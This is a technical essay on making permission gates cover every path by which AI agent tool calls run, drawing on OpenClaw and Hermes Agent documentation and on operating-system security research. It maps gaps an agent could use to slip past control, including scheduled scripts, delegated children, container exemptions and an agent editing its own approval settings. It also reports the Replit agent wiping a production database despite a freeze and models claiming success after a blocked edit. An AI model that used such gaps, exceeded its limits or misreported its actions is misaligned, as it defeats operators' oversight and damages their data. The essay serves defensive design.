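# Gating AI agent tool calls on every execution path

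## What a tool-call gate is and where tool calls come from

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. The model can only produce text, so to delete a file, it outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, such as the terminal tool with a delete command. The runtime, the program that runs the model in a loop, executes the call and returns the result to the model. A tool-call gate is the code that decides, before a call runs, whether the runtime executes it, refuses it or asks a person to decide.

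Instructions to the model are a poor substitute for such code. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture on agent permissions, describes a July 2025 incident on the coding platform Replit. A user had repeatedly told an agent that the code was frozen, but the agent ran a destructive database change anyway. It wiped live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, though a restore later worked. The freeze was only stated in the conversation, and the agent had working credentials for the production database.

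A gate with good rules can still fail if some calls never reach it. People start agent runs by typing, but timers, chat platforms, other agents and background events start them too, and new tools can become available in the middle of a run. Each route through the runtime from a trigger to an effect is an execution path. Which of these paths must a gate cover, and how would an operator know that it covers them? (Security theory calls full coverage complete mediation.)

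### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

Most of the evidence comes from two open-source runtimes. One of them, OpenClaw, runs on the user's own machine or server. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes it as a local gateway process. A gateway is a long-running process that connects an agent to chat platforms, webhooks (web addresses that outside systems can call to trigger work) and other clients. Runs start through the gateway or from the command line, and plugins can attach their own code to many stages of a run.

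Hermes Agent comes from the AI company Nous Research. Its gateway is a single background process that connects the chat platforms, keeps the sessions and runs the scheduler. Nous Research's *Architecture* lists more than 70 built-in tools and describes one agent class that serves the command line, the gateway, code editors, batch runs and the programming interface. The entry points handle platform differences outside that class. Gating is easier with a shared class because most paths run through the same code, but the gate still needs the entry point to supply facts such as who sent the request and whether anyone can answer a question.

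Documentation of this kind records what the developers intend. It is good evidence of which paths exist and weaker evidence that the code gates them.

### The agent loop

OpenClaw's *Agent loop* defines the loop as the run that turns a message into actions and a reply. The runtime receives the message, assembles the context, calls the model, executes tools, streams the output and saves the record. Hermes, as described in Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals*, has the same core loop. The runtime adds the user's message to the history, builds the prompt together with descriptions of the available tools, and calls the model. If the response contains tool calls, the runtime executes them, appends the results and calls the model again. If the response is final text, the runtime saves and returns it.

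Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old backup files. On the first pass, the model outputs a call to list the backup folder, and the runtime runs it and appends the listing. On the second pass, the model outputs a command to delete files selected from the listing. On the third, it outputs a sentence reporting that the files are gone. Only the second tool call deletes anything, and its exact arguments could not be known when the request came in, so a gate has to evaluate each call as it arises. The closing sentence is not reliable evidence of what happened. Nous Research's *Security* warns that after a blocked file write, the model may still report that the edit succeeded.

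The natural place for a gate is the dispatch point, where the runtime passes a tool call to the tool that performs it. A gate can also be attached through a hook, a function that the runtime calls at a fixed moment and that may block the call. In OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks*, the relevant hook is `before_tool_call`, which receives the tool's name and parameters and can rewrite the parameters, block the call or require a person's approval. Several plugins may register handlers for it, which run in order of priority. A block from any handler is final, and another handler cannot lift it by returning "do not block", which counts as no decision.

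Both placements are limited because the gate receives a single call, which can contain a whole program. For example, Hermes has a tool that runs Python scripts, which can delete files through Python's own functions. Nous Research states that such operations are never checked against the list of dangerous shell commands, so in many kinds of session Hermes asks for approval of the whole script before running it.

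### Four controls that are easy to confuse

Operators often speak of "permissions" when they mean one of four different things, and a runtime can have any of them without the others.

Tool filtering determines which tools the model can call. OpenClaw does this with allow and deny lists. A deny entry always wins, and once an allow list has any entry, every tool missing from it is blocked. The tools that remain after all filters and additions are the run's effective tool set. However, filtering works on tool names. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* points out that denying the file-writing tools does not make an agent read-only while it can still run shell commands. The shell alone is enough for the backup deletion.

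A check before execution examines a tool call's arguments as well as its name. Hermes compares each shell command with a curated list of dangerous patterns, including recursive deletes. This check can let the agent list the backup folder but stop it from emptying it, whereas a name filter can't distinguish the two actions if both use the terminal tool. The check can still miss a dangerous command if it misinterprets the text. Nous Research describes its user-written deny rules, which also match command text, as a policy for shell commands and says the rules cannot interpret every script, alias or renamed program.

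The check can result in asking a person for approval, which works only if the question reaches somebody with the authority and time to answer. Nobody can answer during an unattended run, so the runtime needs a rule for that case. One option is to fail closed, which means refusing the call when the gate gets no answer, an error or incomplete information. Hermes does this when an approval prompt expires, after 300 seconds by default. The gate's own check can also time out. According to OpenClaw's general description of hooks, the hook runner aborts a handler that exceeds a time budget set for it and continues with the next. Anyone who builds a gate as a hook therefore needs to know whether the call is refused or allowed when the check is aborted.

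A sandbox confines the process that executes the tool, typically in a container with its own file system. It restricts what the process can touch but does not evaluate the request. With Docker and several other isolated backends, Hermes skips its check for dangerous command patterns, on the grounds that destructive commands inside a container cannot harm the host. The container does protect backups that exist only on the host, but not a backup folder that the operator has mounted inside it with write access. OpenClaw warns that such mounts bypass the sandbox's file system isolation and are writable by default. A sandbox also does little to restrain an agent that holds valid credentials for a remote backup service. The UT Austin lecture makes the same point with a program that publishes grades, since the operating system "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one".

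### One deletion on six paths

Tool calls are easiest to gate when the request arrives as a typed message. In Hermes, the command-line program passes the text to the agent class, the model outputs the delete command, and the runtime sends it to the dispatch point. The requester (the person or system on whose behalf the run acts) is at the terminal, knows which backups are meant and can answer a question.

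The same sentence can come from a phone through the gateway. An adapter for the chat platform converts it into an internal event. The gateway then checks that the sender may use the agent, finds the right session and creates an agent with that session's history. From there the loop is the same, except that the runtime must use the platform's data to establish who the requester is, and must send any question back to a chat where other people may be present. Permission to talk to the agent is also separate from permission to delete backups. Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway* describes a split between administrators and regular users that restricts typed commands such as `/model` but, so far, not access to tools.

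Tool calls can come from a scheduled job. The Hermes scheduler runs in the gateway and checks for due jobs every 60 seconds. For each one, it starts a new agent session with no memory of earlier chats, gives it the stored prompt and delivers the final response when the run ends. If a job runs at 3 a.m. with the prompt "delete old backups", the person who wrote it may be asleep, and may have written it months ago, when the folder held other files. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* explains that an outside event, such as an alert from another service, can also trigger a job through a webhook.

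Delegation means that an agent starts another agent, called a child or subagent, to do part of its task. For example, an agent asked to clean up a server may delegate the backups. According to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, a Hermes child begins with an empty conversation and knows only the goal and context that the parent writes for it. If the user said to keep the December backups, the child knows this only if the parent includes it. The child makes its own tool calls in its own session, usually in the background while the user keeps talking to the parent. A gate attached only to the parent's conversation would therefore miss a child's call to delete those backups. Nous Research also says that children inherit the parent's tools and cannot grant themselves more, and that Hermes removes a few, including the one for asking the user a question. Plugins can start children too. According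 to Nous Research's *Public Subagent Lifecycle API*, that route fails closed when the runtime finds no active parent turn.

A background process can set off the deletion hours after the conversation. Suppose the user asks the agent to copy the backups to a new disk and delete the old ones once the copy is complete. The agent starts the copy in the background and ends its turn. When the copy finishes, the runtime puts a notice into the session. The notice starts a new turn, in which the model outputs the delete command. Nous Research keeps a list of turns that nobody typed, including those started by process notices, results from child agents, periodic "heartbeat" turns and messages that plugins inject. In a local session, whole scripts require approval in these turns, but not in a turn typed by an attached user. The gate's decision therefore depends on the runtime correctly recording what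 started the turn.

In the last case, the user connects the storage provider's server halfway through a session using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside servers offer tools to an agent. This adds a tool for deleting snapshots to the effective tool set. In Hermes, the `/reload-mcp` command rebuilds the set of MCP tools during a session. A call to the new tool contains its name and perhaps a date, but no shell command for a pattern list to match, and the deletion happens on the provider's computers, outside any local sandbox. A gate configured only for the tools present at startup has no rule for the new one. MCP tools can also be called on every other path, such as when a 3 a.m. job starts a child agent that calls one.

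### Effects without a tool call

Even a gate that caught every tool call on these six paths would not control everything the runtime does. Replies are the most common gap. If the 3 a.m. job produces a report on the deleted backups, the scheduler sends it, with any attachments, to the configured chat without the agent calling a sending tool. A report that quotes a configuration file might therefore disclose a password to a group chat. OpenClaw has a separate hook for outgoing messages, `message_sending`, which can rewrite or cancel a delivery, but a plugin that registers only for `before_tool_call` does not check these messages. Nous Research says that Hermes masks recognisable credentials in scheduled deliveries and withholds the original text if the masking code fails, but that it does not detect secrets with no recognisable format.

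Hermes can even deliver a response after the run has ended. It stores final responses in a ledger, and if the gateway crashes before the chat platform confirms receipt, the gateway resends the stored text when it next starts, without running the model. Nous Research also documents a `hermes send` command that lets a script send its output or a file to a chat platform.

Scheduled scripts can also delete things. Nous Research's *Script-Only Cron Jobs* describes a no-agent mode, in which the scheduler runs a script at fixed times and delivers whatever it prints. The agent can set this up itself from a chat message. In the documented example, a memory alarm, the agent makes one tool call to write the script and another to schedule it. The script then runs every five minutes without a model or a tool call. A nightly script that removes old backups would work the same way, so a gate at the dispatch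 point could check the calls that write and schedule the script, but not the nightly runs. The memory alarm job refers to its script by file name, so a later write to that file would change what the scheduler runs next, unless the runtime compares the file with the approved version.

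## What security theory requires of a complete gate

Checking the call that schedules a script does little good if someone can rewrite the script afterward. Operating-system designers faced this kind of problem half a century ago, when people with different clearances began to share one computer. Their principles still give the clearest definition of a complete gate.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out for the US Air Force how a shared computer could withstand a malicious user. In successful attacks, the attacker's program, or the operating system acting on the attacker's behalf, reached data or programs that the attacker had no authority to use. Computers of the time checked the memory references of user programs, but they mostly suspended the check while the operating system was running. In most systems, a service function inside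 the operating system also had no information about who had called it, so there was no basis for allowing or refusing the request.

Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a running program makes against a list of what the program's user may access and how, such as by reading or writing. He required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it (even for the operating system's own requests), and that it be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. He added the size condition because operating systems already had more than 100,000 instructions, and he saw no practical way to validate every control path through one.

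In an agent, the model takes the place of the user program and the runtime takes the place of the operating system. If the agent's shell tool can edit the gate's configuration file, the gate is not tamper-proof. If the scheduler runs tools without calling the gate, the runtime doesn't always invoke it. Like the service function that cannot identify its caller, a deletion tool can receive identical arguments from a chat user, a nightly job and a child agent, with no record of which one sent them.

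### Complete mediation

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The principle therefore applies to a gateway that resends a stored reply after a crash, because that is a recovery path. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of remembering the result of a check to save time, because a change in authority makes the remembered result wrong unless the system updates it. The same concern applies to an "always allow" button, which stores the result of one check for later calls.

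Two of their other principles help explain why gaps last so long. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. If the rules instead specify what is forbidden, as a list of dangerous shell patterns does, a mistake tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. Economy of mechanism calls for small, simple designs, because normal use doesn't reveal improper access paths. An operator who has run an agent for months without trouble has therefore learned little about whether the gate covers every path.

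Saltzer and Schroeder called the principles warnings and did not claim that they guarantee security. A design that violates one needs careful review, but the violation may turn out to be harmless.

### The condition for an agent

Applied to agents, the two works lead to one condition. Before every effect, the gate must have made a decision about the same call, with the same arguments, for the same requester, and that decision must still be valid when the effect occurs. A runtime can violate this condition in three ways.

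The runtime may never call the gate, as when a child agent works outside the one conversation that the gate covers.

Even a gate with sound rules can make the wrong decision if the runtime gives it the wrong context. Suppose a guest in a group chat schedules a nightly job that deletes backups, and the scheduler runs it under the owner's name. The gate receives the correct tool name and arguments but the wrong requester, and it allows the call because the owner may delete backups. The gate can also decide wrongly if the runtime incorrectly records whether anyone is present to answer a question.

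The effect of a tool call may also change between the check and the call's execution. For example, a user approves the deletion of a folder of old backups, but before the command runs, another process moves the December backups into that folder. The command's text is the same, but it now deletes the December backups too. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

The UT Austin lecture describes a way to guard against such changes. The program prepares the exact action, including its targets, content and timing, and computes a digest of it. The digest is a short code that changes if any detail of the action changes. A person approves that digest, and the approval names the approver, works once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before execution, the program compares the digest again and rechecks the facts on which the approval depended. If anything has changed, it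 stops and prepares a new request. For the backups, one of those facts could be the folder's file listing. A short gap remains between the recheck and the deletion unless the tool can do both as one indivisible operation. The lecture presents this as a teaching design and doesn't measure how well it works.

### What a missed path costs

A simple formula shows how coverage and the quality of the rules combine:

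share of dangerous calls blocked = Σ (pᵢ × cᵢ × bᵢ)

The sum runs over all execution paths. For path i, pᵢ is the share of all dangerous calls that take that path, cᵢ is 1 if the runtime calls the gate there and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the share of dangerous calls that the gate blocks when the runtime calls it.

Suppose the gate blocks 98% of the dangerous calls that reach it, but 20% of all dangerous calls come from scheduled jobs that bypass it. The gate then blocks 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784, or 78.4%, of all dangerous calls. Out of 1,000 dangerous calls, 216 run: 16 that the gate wrongly allowed and 200 that never reached it. Perfect rules would stop only the 16, while connecting the scheduler to the existing gate would stop 196 of the 200. The operator can't discover this from the gate's log, which omits the calls that bypassed the gate and so shows a blocking rate of 98%.

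Wrong context and late changes lower b but leave c at 1. Suppose the operator connects the scheduler to the gate, but the gate can't tell who created a job and so blocks only 70% of the dangerous calls there. Across all paths, it then blocks 92.4% of dangerous calls.

These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the shares stay fixed, which is reasonable for accidents. But an attacker who knows about the unguarded path will send everything through it, and the share blocked will fall to zero. Even without an attacker, a model whose call is refused may try another tool on a weaker path. The formula also weights all calls equally, regardless of how much damage each one does.

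### Where to put the check

An operator can check requests at each entry point, check tool calls at one dispatch point, or rely on the operating system.

| Place of the check | What it has to go on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry point | The sender, the channel and the original request | Tool calls, because the model has not output them yet; any entry point without a check |
| One dispatch point | The tool's name, its exact arguments and any context the runtime passes along | Effects inside a tool; effects without a tool call; code that runs a tool by another route |
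| The operating system | The files, processes and network connections that local programs use | The person behind the request; the meaning of an action on a remote service |

Placing checks at entry points also means maintaining the same rule in several places. With six entry points, there are six copies of the rule, and whoever adds a seventh entry point has to remember to include the check. Checks that guard only the usual route can also be bypassed, a problem already known from operating systems. Programs normally ask the operating system for a service, such as opening a file, through small wrapper functions in a shared library. Jain and Sekar, in *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, note that some early tools placed their checks in these wrappers, which was easy and efficient. They judged the approach unsuitable for security because a program could skip the wrapper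 and make the request directly. A gate in a chat adapter has the same weakness if the scheduler can reach the tools without the adapter.

The dispatch point remains the best place to make the main decision about whether to allow a tool call, but someone has to verify that every call goes through it, since a plugin that calls a tool's function directly would bypass it. Entry points are still needed to establish who sent the request, and the runtime must carry the sender's identity unchanged to the dispatch point.

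The operating system can check local effects that the dispatch point can't track, such as a script opening a file. But if the runtime uses one system account for all users, the operating system can't distinguish the owner's deletion from the guest's.

### Why one approval can cover many effects

A shell command reaches the gate as a single call, as do the Python scripts that Hermes can run. Once the gate approves the command, it can start other programs that change thousands of files or send data over the network without another check.

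The text of a command often doesn't determine its effects. If the command is "run the backup clean-up script", the result depends on what the script contains at that moment, which folder it starts in, which settings it reads and which files it finds, so a gate that approves the command has approved little more than a name. A person asked to approve the whole script can read its contents, but even a careful reader can't know which files it will delete if the list is determined only when the script runs.

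A narrower tool makes the effects of a call easier to predict. A tool that deletes one backup, identified by its number, has a single intended effect that follows from its arguments, so deciding on the call is close to deciding on the effect. Such a tool is less flexible than a shell, and flexibility is the main reason for giving an agent a shell. If the agent keeps the shell, operating-system limits have to restrict the effects that the gate could not predict.

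### How researchers verified the hooks in Linux

Two studies tested whether a set of checks in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was complete. Both concern Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework of hooks inside the kernel at which a security module can refuse an operation. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) explains why the hooks are placed beside the operations rather than at the system call boundary, where every request from a program enters the kernel. If an object is checked at the boundary, another can take its place before the kernel acts. A hook beside the operation checks the object that the kernel will use. However, operations are scattered through the kernel, so it is hard to know whether every one has a hook in front of it.

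Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, looked for missing hooks without running the kernel. They distinguished complete mediation, which requires some check before every sensitive operation, from complete authorization, which requires that check to test for the right permission.

The method labels variables in the source code that hold any of 12 kinds of protected kernel object, including files, running tasks and network sockets. Each variable starts as "unchecked" and becomes "checked" when its object passes a hook. Functions that perform a sensitive operation on an object they receive accept only "checked" objects. CQUAL, a program that analyses source code, reports an error wherever an unchecked object could reach such a function. The full procedure also looks for variables that receive a new object after the check, since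 the old check doesn't cover the new object. Modified compiler code and scripts added most of the labels, because the kernel was too large to label by hand.

The analysis found several potential vulnerabilities, and the researchers showed that one was exploitable. Later kernel releases included the fix. The method left out global variables, which made up less than 2% of the protected objects.

Edwards and colleagues instead recorded a running kernel. They altered the compiler so that the kernel logged its sensitive operations, and they also logged the hook calls. They assumed that developers had placed most hooks correctly, so an inconsistency probably indicated a mistake. One of their rules was that the same operation, in the same system call with the same inputs, must require the same authorizations whichever path the kernel takes to it.

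They tested Linux 2.4.16 with performance benchmarks, a vulnerability scanner, a compilation of the kernel, ordinary use and a few programs of their own. The anomalies match the three ways in which a gate can fail:

- An old 16-bit version of the call that sets a process's groups had no hook. Most of the old calls convert their values and pass them to the modern version, which has a hook, but this one did the work itself.
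- One command for changing the recorded owner of a file's signals required a specific permission. Another command could clear the same field after only a general check. A hook ran, but it asked the wrong question.
- The kernel rechecked permission at each ordinary read, because permissions can change after a program opens a file. It didn't recheck when a program read a file that it had mapped into memory, so access could outlast the permission.

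The LSM community patched all the anomalies except memory-mapped reads. It decided instead that programs must not memory-map files that need a check at every read.

The 16-bit call is the closest parallel to a forgotten command or compatibility route in an agent runtime. The standard library of the time did not include it, so the researchers had to write a low-level program to reach it, and ordinary testing would never have triggered it. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge this limit of testing. One of their benchmarks, LMBench, exercised only about 20% of the kernel's code. Static analysis complements testing because it can follow paths that no test has run, but it produces more false alarms and has trouble working out which permission each operation should require.

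Both studies show that skilled kernel programmers missed some gaps, even on a project devoted to access checks. But the studies come from the same IBM team and examine one framework at an early stage, so we can't use them to estimate how many gaps to expect in an agent runtime.

### What went wrong in a working sandbox

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes the problems that arose over several versions of Janus, a sandbox that checks a program's system calls. When the program asks to open a file, a kernel hook pauses it while a separate Janus process checks the request against a policy and allows or denies it. If the program starts another process, Janus attaches to the new process and applies the same policy. A gate for agents needs to do the same when an agent delegates to another agent.

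MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) describe the paper as lessons learned and note that it has no hard performance numbers. The paper gives no failure rates either, but it explains in detail how a gate that receives every call can still make the wrong decision.

Some errors came from keeping a separate copy of the kernel's state. Janus recorded the type of each network connection when the program created it, and relied on that record later. It did not account for an operation that could change which connection a number referred to, so its record became wrong. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and others had reviewed it, but the mistake survived for several years until a rewrite. The fix was to get the current type from the kernel. An agent gate that keeps its own list of who owns which session can become wrong in the same way.

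Janus also had to interpret file paths exactly as the kernel would, and at first it got some of them wrong. This task is harder for a gate that uses shell text to predict which files a command will touch.

Programs could also get around restrictions indirectly. A program that couldn't open files might still create a file by crashing and leaving a memory dump, or get data from a helper process with wider access. In an agent, a child or an outside MCP server can be that helper.

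Garfinkel focuses mostly on changes made between check and use. Two processes working together could alter a file path after Janus had approved it. He describes three successive attempts to prevent one form of this attack by forbidding certain operations on links between files, and each left a gap. Janus's protection against changes to a call's arguments worked better. It copied the arguments into protected kernel memory before the check, and the kernel then used that same copy. This code made up about a quarter of a kernel module of under 2,000 lines.

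An agent runtime can do the equivalent by giving the gate and the tool the same frozen copy of the arguments. OpenClaw plugins can rewrite a call's parameters, so it matters whether the last rewrite comes before or after the gate's decision.

Refusing requests also caused problems. Some programs start with high privileges and ask the system to remove them. Garfinkel found that several common programs never checked whether this request had succeeded, so a sandbox that denied it left them running with high privileges. For an agent told to copy backups and then delete the originals, refusing only the copy would be worse than allowing both actions.

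### Where the comparison with operating systems breaks down

The comparison works well for coverage. In both cases, code that is not fully trusted requests actions from other code through many routes, and one overlooked route is enough to defeat the rules. The comparison is weaker in several other respects.

A normal program can't open a file without going through the kernel, because the processor enforces the boundary. In an agent runtime, the gate may be ordinary code in the same program as the tools and plugins, so whether the runtime always calls it depends on programmers following a convention.

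Kernel developers also work with a known set of operations. Zhang and colleagues could list their 12 kinds of object before they began. An agent's tools can change during a run, so its gate needs a rule for tools that nobody has classified. The principle of fail-safe defaults implies that the gate should refuse them.

The requester's identity is also harder to establish for an agent's tool call than for an operating system process. A kernel records which account owns each process, but an agent's context can mix the user's request with web pages, emails and the output of other tools, any of which may have led the model to make a particular call. The runtime can establish who started the run, but not reliably whose words led to that call. A gate can therefore enforce the same-requester requirement for the run as a whole, but only partly for each call.

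The gap between check and use is also much longer for agents than in Janus, where an attacker had to exploit a brief interval. A person may take minutes to answer an approval request, and a scheduled job may run months after somebody approved it. Files and permissions change over such periods even without an attacker.

An agent's gate differs most from Anderson's monitor in how it decides. Anderson's monitor looks up in a list whether a user may write to a file, while an agent's gate often has to judge whether a particular deletion is a sensible way to carry out a particular request. It will sometimes be wrong even if every call reaches it. Some designers may give that judgement to a second language model, which is far too large to meet Anderson's condition that people can analyse and test the mechanism thoroughly. However, the code that calls the second model, waits for its verdict and refuses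 the tool call if none comes can still be small enough to test.

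## How runtimes gate sessions in which someone can answer

Hermes and OpenClaw both run a series of automatic checks before prompting a person. The order of the checks determines which settings can override others and whether the person's answer applies to the call that finally runs.

### A delete command in Hermes

Suppose a user writes to Hermes from a phone and asks it to delete old backups. The gateway first decides whether the sender may talk to the agent at all. By default it refuses anyone whom the owner has neither listed nor paired. On most chat platforms, a stranger who writes receives an eight-character code, and the owner has an hour to approve it on the command line. This sender is allowed, and the model outputs a recursive delete of the backup folder. Nous Research describes the checks on such a command separately, but its descriptions fix their order:

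1. **Fixed blocklist.** Hermes refuses a short list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the root of the file system or formatting the live disk. No setting or approval lifts this refusal. Hermes also refuses any command whose quotation marks it can't parse.
2. **User deny rules.** The user can list text patterns for commands that must never run. If one matches, Hermes blocks the command and tells the model not to retry or rephrase it.
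3. **Container exemption.** If commands run in Docker or another isolated backend, Hermes skips the remaining checks and runs the command.
4. **Dangerous patterns.** A recursive delete matches the list. A command that matches nothing runs without a question.
5. **Allowlist.** If the user has permanently approved this kind of command, it runs silently.
6. **Approval mode.** In `manual` mode, Hermes asks the user. In `smart` mode, the default, a second language model first assesses the risk. It approves low-risk commands for that one time, refuses clearly dangerous ones and leaves uncertain cases to the user. In `off` mode, the command runs.
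7. **Timeout.** If the user doesn't answer within 300 seconds, Hermes refuses the command.

The first two checks can run in either order, since each can only refuse. It matters more that both run before the approval mode is applied, because a user can then turn off all questions and still keep a few absolute prohibitions. Other runtimes follow the same principle. Docker's *Permissions* describes an order of deny, allow and then ask, and Anthropic states that deny rules in its coding agent, Claude Code, apply even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

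Hermes discards an expired question, so a late answer can't allow the deletion to run. The user has to send a new message, which leads to a new tool call and a new question.

An "always" answer lasts much longer. Hermes stores a pattern, and the documented example is `rm`, the delete command, with no folder attached, so the entry can cover deletions the user never saw. Hermes also has a helper that proposes allowlist entries from past approvals. It never proposes recursive deletes, however often the user has approved them, but the user can still create such an entry by answering "always".

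Removing an allowlist entry takes effect more slowly than adding one. Hermes reads the allowlist at startup, so an entry the user removes stays active in a running session until Hermes restarts or next writes the list. A new deny rule takes effect immediately, so adding one is the quicker way to revoke a permission.

The gate's own settings also need protection. Hermes stores the approval mode in its main configuration file. Nous Research lists that file among those the agent's file tools can write but not read, and most changes to the approval settings take effect without a restart. Unless another check intervenes, the agent could therefore change its own approval settings, and the gate falls short of Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. An optional setting confines the file tools to chosen folders but doesn't restrict shell commands, so an operator who wants to rule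 out such changes needs operating-system permissions on the file.

### When Hermes asks about a whole script

A Python script can delete the folder without a shell command, so in chat and other gateway sessions, Hermes prompts the user once to approve the whole script before it starts. If the user refuses or doesn't respond, the script doesn't run.

Hermes exempts scripts from approval in local sessions, such as those on the command line, in the desktop app or in a code editor, if the attached user typed the message that started the turn and someone who can answer approvals is still attached when the script starts. If the user closes the window in between, the script needs approval. Under the exemption, Hermes requires approval only for shell commands that the script sends through its terminal tool.

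As a result, in `manual` mode, Hermes asks the person at the keyboard to approve a recursive delete in the shell but not the same deletion in Python. It would ask a user on a phone about both. Nous Research presents the exemption as the rule that the command-line program already followed. The exemption spares the user from reading every script, and an attached user can stop a run. But a script can empty a folder before anyone reacts, so the user's presence protects the backups only if Hermes asks first.

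### What the container exemption leaves open

Nous Research treats the container as the security boundary, so it recommends containers for production gateways and says that they remove the need for dangerous-command approval entirely. This position has considerable merit, because a container limits a command's local effects whatever its text, while a pattern list relies on the text to predict them. Hermes also removes nearly all special Linux privileges from its Docker containers and by default passes them no environment variables from the host.

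However, a command run in a container can still harm a remote system or disclose data. The list of dangerous patterns includes deleting database tables, pointing Docker commands at another machine and putting a secret into a web request, so the container doesn't replace the checks that the exemption removes. For example, a container alone would not have protected the production database in the Replit incident.

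How far a command can reach depends on what the operator and the agent's extensions put into the container:

- **Credentials.** Hermes automatically forwards environment variables that a loaded skill (a package of instructions for a task) declares, and it can mount the skill's credential files. The mounts are read-only, but code in the container can still read a credential and use it. Nous Research itself warns that such code can send forwarded variables elsewhere.
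- **Network access.** The hardening flags that Hermes documents for Docker limit privileges, the number of processes and temporary storage. None of them restricts the network.
- **Files.** In persistent mode, the container's workspace is a folder on the host, and a recursive delete there destroys work that would have outlasted the session.

The exemption is safe for a container without useful credentials, network access or valuable mounts, but an agent usually needs at least one of these to do its work. Deny rules partly address this, because Hermes applies them before the exemption. Nous Research states this order explicitly for deny rules but not for the fixed blocklist, so an operator who relies on the blocklist inside a container should test it there.

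A runtime can also keep both controls. NVIDIA's *Which Agent Stack Lets Operators Approve or Deny OpenClaw Network Requests* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox and shows blocked network requests to an operator for approval. The description comes from the vendor and includes no measurements, but the design addresses the gap directly because the operator reviews effects that would leave the sandbox.

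### One call through OpenClaw

In OpenClaw, the deletion goes through plugin checks first. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, these start with trusted tool policies, which are rules for the whole installation, such as a budget or a workspace limit. Policies that ship with OpenClaw run before those from installed plugins. The operator must enable these plugins, and they must declare each policy in advance. Ordinary `before_tool_call` handlers run next. According to OpenClaw, a handler that fails or exceeds its time limit, 15 seconds by default, blocks the call, so this hook fails closed.

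Handlers can also receive details about the requester that the runtime has established: the channel, account, sender and whether the sender is the owner. OpenClaw advises plugin authors to treat a missing field as unproven and to refuse the call if their policy depends on that field. In its example, owners can use every tool, maintainers in one Discord account can use a few tools for reading and messaging, and a run with no known requester can use none.

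Once a handler requests a person's approval, OpenClaw freezes the call's arguments, so later handlers can block the call but not rewrite it. At worst, a block prevents a deletion that the person approved. A rewrite could substitute another folder, and the approval would then cover a deletion that nobody had seen. Janus used a similar protection, copying a system call's arguments before checking them.

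Before any plugin requests approval, each handler receives the original arguments, even if an earlier handler has rewritten them, and the last rewrite takes effect. One plugin can therefore accept the folder that the model named for deletion while another plugin redirects the deletion to a different folder. A person asked for approval can also be misled, because the plugin writes the question. If it uses the original arguments, the person may read about one folder and approve the deletion of another. A plugin author can avoid this by rewriting the arguments and requesting approval in the same handler, and by describing the rewritten call in the question.

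The hook has less control over tools that belong to another company's agent. OpenClaw can run OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The hook can block a call to one of Codex's own tools but can't rewrite the call's arguments.

### Whether OpenClaw asks about commands

A shell command that passes the plugins reaches a separate system for commands on the host. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists `full` as the default security setting for the gateway machine and connected devices, so a command doesn't have to match an allowlist. The setting for asking someone is `off` by default. The backup deletion would therefore run unless a plugin or a stricter setting stopped it. For commands that run in a sandbox, the default security setting is `deny`.

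The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* already described running without approval as the default on the host. For cases where a required question can reach nobody, it gave the default as `full` in one place and `deny` in another. By July, the document listed `deny` as the fallback for operators who leave it unset. This helped only operators who had turned questions on.

According to OpenClaw's *Permission modes*, an operator can block all host commands, allow only listed ones, require a person's approval for unlisted ones, or choose `auto`, in which a second model reviews most unlisted commands first. The reviewer can approve a single execution of low or medium risk, refuse with a reason, or pass the decision to a person. After three refusals in a row on the gateway, a person has to decide.

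Both runtimes offer a second model as the first reviewer, but they send it different commands. Hermes sends commands that match a list of dangerous ones, so a way of deleting backups that isn't on the list runs without review. OpenClaw's `auto` mode sends commands that don't match a list of permitted ones, so the model would review that deletion. By Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, `auto` is the better design. But an OpenClaw operator has to select it, while Hermes reviews the commands on its list by default.

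When OpenClaw does require an approval, the approval covers the command's text, the working directory, the environment and the contents of the script file that the command runs, according to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*. OpenClaw refuses to run the command if any of these changes after approval. If it can't establish which file a command will execute, it refuses to offer an approval. Someone who approves the backup clean-up script is therefore protected against a later edit to it. OpenClaw calls this file binding best-effort, and it covers programs and scripts but not the data they process. If somebody moves the December backups into the folder after the approval, the approved script will still delete them.

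An "always" answer also covers less in OpenClaw than in Hermes. It applies only to the exact arguments and the directory in which the user gave it. Permissions that OpenClaw generated before version 2026.8.1 weren't tied to a directory and stop working after an upgrade.

### The approval as a database record

An approval request may appear on a phone, a web page and in a chat at the same time, and two people may answer it differently. OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design from July 2026, describes how one answer reaches the waiting tool call. OpenClaw had kept pending approvals in the memory of a single process, with separate code for commands and plugins. The design replaces this with one database record per approval.

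The record starts as pending and can change state only once. It becomes:

- allowed, if a reviewer explicitly approves;
- denied, if a reviewer refuses, if a trusted component returns an invalid answer or if the question has no route to a reviewer;
- expired, at the deadline;
- cancelled, if the run ends early or the gateway restarts.

Only the allowed state lets the call run.

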